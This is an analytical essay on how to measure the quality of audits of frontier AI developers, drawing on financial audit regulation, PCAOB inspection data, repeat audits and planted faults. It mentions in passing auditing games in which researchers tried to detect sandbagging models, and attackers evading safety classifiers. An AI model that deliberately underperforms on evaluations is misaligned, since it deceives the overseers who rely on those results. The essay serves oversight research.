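All this evidence overrepresents failures, because a leaked spreadsheet or a fine attracts attention, while a company that quietly fixes a fault before its auditor arrives leaves almost no trace. Still, *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it had stopped using hiring algorithms for jobs in New York because of the law. During FTI's audit, X corrected its internal instructions on handling requests for data. It also added a way to turn off personalised recommendations in a part of the service that had lacked one, though FTI did not have time to test it. No one has counted such changes across companies.

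The fall in negative conclusions that KPMG reports is similarly hard to interpret. Platforms may have improved, or they may have learned which documents their auditors want. Auditors may have become more lenient, or may have withheld conclusions on the duties platforms were most likely to fail. KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in concluding that they improved.

The Gujarat trial could separate such explanations because it had a comparison group and a second set of readings. The EU requires audits of every platform above a certain size, so there are no similar unaudited platforms for comparison. New York could have measured bias in hiring before and after its law, but few employers had published anything before it. Even if fraud at Delve were proven, it would not show how common fake reports are among other firms' clients. Measuring that would require repeating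 the auditors' tests for a random sample of SOC 2 reports.

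## How audit quality is measured

The usual definition of audit quality comes from *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), by the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo. It is the chance that an auditor both discovers a fault in the client's accounts and reports it. If auditors discover a fraction *d* of the faults that exist, and report a fraction *r* of those they discover, audit quality is

q = d × r.

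In an AI audit, whether the auditor finds problems depends mainly on skill, time and access, while whether they report them depends mainly on independence. Audit quality requires both, so even a highly skilled auditor has an audit quality of zero if they never report the problems they find.

Readers of an audit report cannot observe how often the auditor finds problems or how often it reports the ones it finds. If the auditor overlooks a product that runs without the biology safeguard, nobody knows there was anything to find. If the auditor notices the gap but leaves it out of the report, only the auditor and perhaps the developer know, and both have reasons to keep quiet. Either way, the public sees the same clean report that a compliant developer would get. DeAngelo therefore defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both find a problem and report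 it.

The quality of an audit can also differ between its readers. If the auditor tells the developer's board about a fault and the developer redacts it from the public version, the board gets a better audit than the public.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 20 out of 100 developers have a serious fault, and auditors raise no false alarms. If auditors discover 60% of the faults and report half of those they discover, they will find 12 and report six. The other 94 developers get clean reports, but 14 of them have a fault. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a developer has a fault only from 20% to about 15%.

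Better auditors, who discover 90% of faults and report 95% of those, would leave about three faulty developers among 83 clean reports, or 3.5%. In general, if a fraction *p* of developers have a fault, the chance that one with a clean report has a fault is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

| Faults discovered | Discovered faults reported | Audit quality | Chance of a fault after a clean report, if 20% of developers have one | The same, if 50% have one |
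|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% | 12% | 35% |
| 60% | 95% | 57% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 95% | 86% | 3.5% | 13% |

The weak auditors in the first row would improve more by reporting more of the faults they already find than by using better detection tools. If they found every fault but still reported only half, the chance of a fault after a clean report would be 11%.

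The last column shows that a clean report also means less in an industry with more faults, even if the auditors are equally good. Outsiders usually do not know how common faults are and cannot work it out from the audit results. In the first row, auditors reported six faults per 100 developers. The good auditors in the last row would report the same number if only 7% of developers had a fault, and a clean report would then leave a 1% chance of an undetected fault. Someone who knows only that six developers in 100 failed cannot tell whether that chance is 1% or 15%.

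DeAngelo's definition also leaves out false alarms. An auditor who failed every developer would score 100%. If the weak auditors also wrongly failed one sound developer in ten, they would fail eight sound developers and six faulty ones, so most of their failing reports would be wrong. A useful measure of AI auditors has to count both kinds of error, as Taylor and colleagues did when their blue team labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

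### Inspecting the auditor's files

The best-developed system for measuring audit quality is in American financial auditing. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Every year, its inspectors visit each firm with more than 100 such clients, and they visit other firms at least every three years. They choose some of the firm's finished audits, with no input from the firm, then read parts of the working papers and interview the audit team.

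The most widely used inspection result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains that in these audits, the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. The client's accounts may still be correct. The firm often does more work afterwards, which may confirm the opinion or reveal an error it missed, but inspectors usually do not have enough information to predict which.

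By this standard, an AI audit is deficient if the auditor reports that a safeguard covers every channel after reading only the developer's list of channels, even if that list turns out to be complete.

*PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, from 780 audits at 143 firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives separate figures for the largest firms.

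| Firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 48% | 33% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms with fewer clients, outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
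| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

These rates do not show what share of all audits is deficient, because inspectors choose most audits based on risk and only some at random. Inspectors also review only parts of each audit and do not try to find every deficiency.

Few deficiencies turn out to involve wrong accounts. The Center for Audit Quality reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. About 39 of those audits were deficient, going by the firms' individual deficiency rates. The Center, which represents the audit profession, presents the figure as reassuring. But most companies' accounts are sound, so most audit opinions will be right even if the auditor did little to check them. In the example above, an auditor who passed all 100 developers without checking any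 would be right about 80 of them.

### Better auditors or a gentler inspector

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of the Big Four's rate falling from 20% to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% or 17%. The post suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. Under President Trump, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post also notes that the Big Four's latest inspection reports are dated over a span of nine weeks, while the previous year's all had the same date. This could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, though the post describes this as speculation.

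Other evidence on whether inspectors have become more lenient is mixed. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties halved, although the PCAOB had settled most of the year's cases before its previous chair left. However, Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025. The fault rate for foreign members of global networks rose slightly, which would be unexpected if inspectors had become lenient with everyone.

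The firms may also have improved. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. When rates fell in 2024, the PCAOB's staff cited specific changes at the larger firms, such as more work on site, better training and closer supervision. This time its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the regulator was still trying to identify what had produced the results.

A deficiency rate depends on both how careful the auditor is and how strict the inspector is. If a regulator reported that deficiencies in AI audits had halved, readers would need to know whether it had changed its inspectors, its methods or the way it chose which audits to inspect.

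Inspectors of AI audits would also need working papers, and the Illinois limits on note-taking and copying could leave these with very little detail. If the auditor did record a fault, an inspector could check whether the published report left it out. This is one of the few direct ways to check the reporting half of audit quality.

### Repeating the audit

A second team that repeats an audit can find what the first one missed. Brundage and colleagues list repeat audits among the inspection methods an AI audit regulator might use, provided the second team gets equivalent access. The repeat readings in Gujarat worked on the same principle.

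Comparing two audits can give an estimate of how many faults both teams missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults and the second, working separately, finds 10, with six faults on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all faults. If its 12 are 60% of the total, there are about 20 faults. The teams found 16 different faults between them, so both missed about four. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging some and checking what share of a second catch is tagged.

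The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are about equally easy to find. If the developer had another 20 faults that neither team's methods could detect, the teams' lists would be the same, but the first team's true discovery rate would be 30%, half the calculated rate. Two AI evaluators who learned their methods in the same small community are likely to miss the same faults, so a second team with a different background would provide a better check.

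Repeating an audit is also expensive. An audit at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels costs $1 million or more, and few specialists are available to repeat it. The developer's systems may have changed by the time the second team arrives. Repeating only a random part of each audit would be cheaper, but it would work only if the first team did not know in advance which part.

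### Planting faults

Researchers can plant faults in a system and check whether auditors find them, as in the auditing games described earlier. These games test whether auditors find faults but not whether they would report them under pressure, because the blue team has no client hoping for a clean report.

A regulator could test both whether an auditor notices faults and whether it reports them by planting a fault in a real audit. With the developer's agreement, the regulator might leave the biology classifier off a small internal tool that carries only harmless traffic. The auditor would be under the usual commercial pressure and would not know that the fault was a test. If the report did not mention the fault, the regulator could check the working papers to see whether the auditor had noticed it.

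To test an auditor with planted faults, a regulator would need help from the developer, which might warn the auditor. The regulator would also need many tests. If an audit firm found six out of ten planted faults, its true discovery rate could lie between 26% and 88% at 95% confidence. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points would take more than 90 tests, which is hardly feasible in live audits but quite easy with AI agents in a laboratory. Laboratory figures will therefore be more precise, although they measure less of what matters.

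### Comparing auditors' conclusions

Brundage and colleagues suggest also measuring audit quality by whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct conclusion, and they can give the same documents to many auditors.

The rate at which auditors agree can be misleading when nearly everyone passes. Two auditors who each pass 95% of developers at random will agree about 90% of the time. Researchers can correct for this, as Marino and colleagues did with their weighted kappa, but no correction will reveal a mistake that all the auditors make. Auditors can also agree without having checked equally well, as they did in the EU audits of rules on paid promotions.

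When a question has a right answer, disagreement between auditors puts a lower limit on their error rate, because at least one of them must be wrong. If two auditors disagree about 20% of developers, their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because they may also give the same wrong answer about other developers. On a question such as whether a risk is acceptable, disagreement may only mean that the criterion is vague.

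### Waiting for something to go wrong

Later incidents seem the most natural test of audit quality, because an auditor who approved a safeguard shortly before it failed owes an explanation and could lose a licence under Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill.

With so few frontier developers, serious incidents will probably be too rare to separate good auditors from bad ones. Suppose again that one developer in five has a serious fault, and that each fault has a 5% chance per year of causing a visible disaster. Across the six companies that signed the White House accord, the public would see a disaster at a developer with a clean report about once every 24 years with the weak auditors from the first example, and about once every 115 years with the good ones. Ten years without such a disaster would therefore be weak evidence about which kind of auditor the companies had hired.

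Incidents also depend on luck and on events after the audit, such as the discovery of a new jailbreak. Smaller failures are more common, which makes them more useful for measuring audit quality. Each time a developer discovers a gap like the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor chats, a regulator could ask which auditors had worked with the developer while the gap existed, whether it was within the scope of their audits, and what they had done to look for it.

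### Fees, hours and size

Fees, hours and the size of the audit firm are easy to measure, so people often use them as signs of quality. They are most informative when they are low. If a fee would not cover the cost of a proper audit, as in Gujarat, the client probably did not get one, whereas a high fee shows only that the auditor could afford to do the work.

DeAngelo argued that larger firms give better audits because they have more clients to lose if someone catches them hiding a fault. The PCAOB's figures partly fit this. The Big Four had far lower deficiency rates in 2025 than BDO or Grant Thornton. But the group of smaller US firms with more than 100 listed clients had a lower rate than either BDO or Grant Thornton, at 18%. These comparisons are rough, because inspectors reviewed only 29 audits at BDO and 27 at Grant Thornton, and the firms' clients differ.

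Judging AI auditors by size would rank the large accounting and consulting firms above specialists such as METR and Apollo Research. The large firms have more to lose from a scandal, which should make them more likely to report the faults they find, but their size is little evidence that they can find faults in a frontier model.

### Asking the auditors

Surveys can reveal what published reports leave out. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, collected 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They concluded that without clear standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that an AI system has been audited, and that such claims may make harm worse.

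Auditors are an especially useful source on whether faults are reported, because they know what their clients suppressed, such as the unpublished bias audits in New York. They are a much worse source on whether audits find faults in the first place, since they cannot list the ones they missed. The 2022 survey covered algorithmic auditing in general and predates most of today's work inside frontier companies.

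### What accreditation tests

Accreditation is meant to spare customers from judging auditors themselves. The International Organization for Standardization and its sister body, the IEC, published the main international standard for AI auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO, 2025).

A company that develops or uses AI sets up a management system, meaning its policies and objectives and the processes for achieving them. A certification body audits that system against the standard ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate. An accreditation body can use a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, to assess the certification body.

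Fairly strict conflict-of-interest rules bar a certification body from advising its certification clients on how to manage AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". Its staff may teach public courses, but only with generic material. It must also carry insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' revenue.

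The standard also covers the technical competence of audit teams, how long an audit should take, how to sample a client with several sites, and when to return for follow-up audits. ISO says auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.

All of this concerns audits of management systems. For the biology safeguard, an accredited certifier could confirm that the developer has a process for assessing misuse and testing the classifier, but the test could still be far too easy, as it could in a compliance review. To notice that, the certifier would need to know which steps in making a biological weapon are hard and how attackers get around classifiers. An expert on management systems may know neither, just as an expert on hospital administration may be unable to judge a surgeon's skill.

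Certification can still be worthwhile. Anthropic's classifiers missed the contractor chats because of an organisational failure, and a good management auditor might have asked who was responsible for keeping the list of channels complete.

Brundage and colleagues want a separate accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An endorsement in biology could require relevant laboratory experience. The endorsement would be more convincing if applicants also had to find planted faults, because someone with the right degree can still overlook a missing classifier. The working groups that will write California's standards for AI auditors could include such a test.

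### Auditing the auditors

Accreditation is mostly based on auditors' abilities. To check their work, Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards, inspect audits, accredit firms, fine them or withdraw their accreditation, and refer serious violations for enforcement. Government approval would give its standards legal authority, and the body could compete for experts by paying more than government salaries.

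Such a body would need legislation. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent watchdogs that publish reports at least quarterly. The watchdogs would assess how many audits the field can carry out, whether audit reports contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, and how often auditors agree. Brundage and colleagues warn that people start to work towards a metric once they are judged by it. For example, if inspectors counted pages of evidence, audit firms would soon produce more pages.

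An obvious objection to inspecting auditors is that someone would have to judge whether the inspectors were competent and honest, and then someone would have to judge that person. Stein and colleagues note that an audit of an auditor follows much the same steps as the original audit, in which someone develops methods, collects evidence and judges it. Each step can go wrong in the same ways.

The argument over the Big Four's results shows that the objection is realistic. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and have 30 days to challenge it with the PCAOB's board. They can then ask the SEC to review the findings before publication. This whole process is confidential by law, so if the board removed ten findings from a draft, the public would see only the final version.

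Checks on auditors can be useful without being perfect, particularly for reporting, because they can deter auditors from hiding the faults they find. Suppose a regulator repeats one audit in ten and catches a hidden fault half the time. An auditor who hides a fault then has a 5% chance of being caught. If leniency would secure a contract worth $1 million, but a firm that was caught would lose its accreditation and $30 million in business, the expected loss from hiding the fault is $1.5 million, which is more than the contract is worth.

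The prospect of inspection does much less to improve discovery. It may persuade an audit firm to hire better people or turn down work it cannot do, but it cannot make an auditor find a fault they do not know how to find. Inspectors with no better methods than the auditor would miss the same faults.

Some evidence of audit quality does not depend on a second expert's judgment. If a regulator plants a fault and the auditor fails to report it, the regulator already knows that the fault existed. The regulator could publish its planted faults after each round of tests so that outsiders could judge whether they were realistic. It could also publish its draft findings alongside the final ones, as METR did with the two versions of its review of Claude Opus 4.6.

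Regulators can also check one another. While American deficiency rates fell, an international survey of audit regulators reported a slight rise in inspection findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The contrast does not prove that the PCAOB became lenient, because the two sets of inspections cover different audits, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask whether it did. Brundage and colleagues want their proposed body to have several funding sources and be acceptable in more than one country, partly so that no single government can control it.

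A regulator must also avoid relying too much on the firms it inspects. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' own internal assessments to identify risky clients. That could direct inspectors to the riskier audits and let them cover more audits overall. But the assessments would omit any problem the firm had not noticed, so the regulator would still need to choose some audits at random.

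An AI version of the PCAOB would have far fewer audits to choose from. The PCAOB reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four in 2025, enough for a meaningful comparison between years. If an AI regulator inspected six audits and found one deficient, the true deficiency rate could lie anywhere from below 1% to 64%. The regulator would do better to publish a full account of each inspection, including what evidence the auditor had, what evidence was missing, and why the inspectors thought it mattered.
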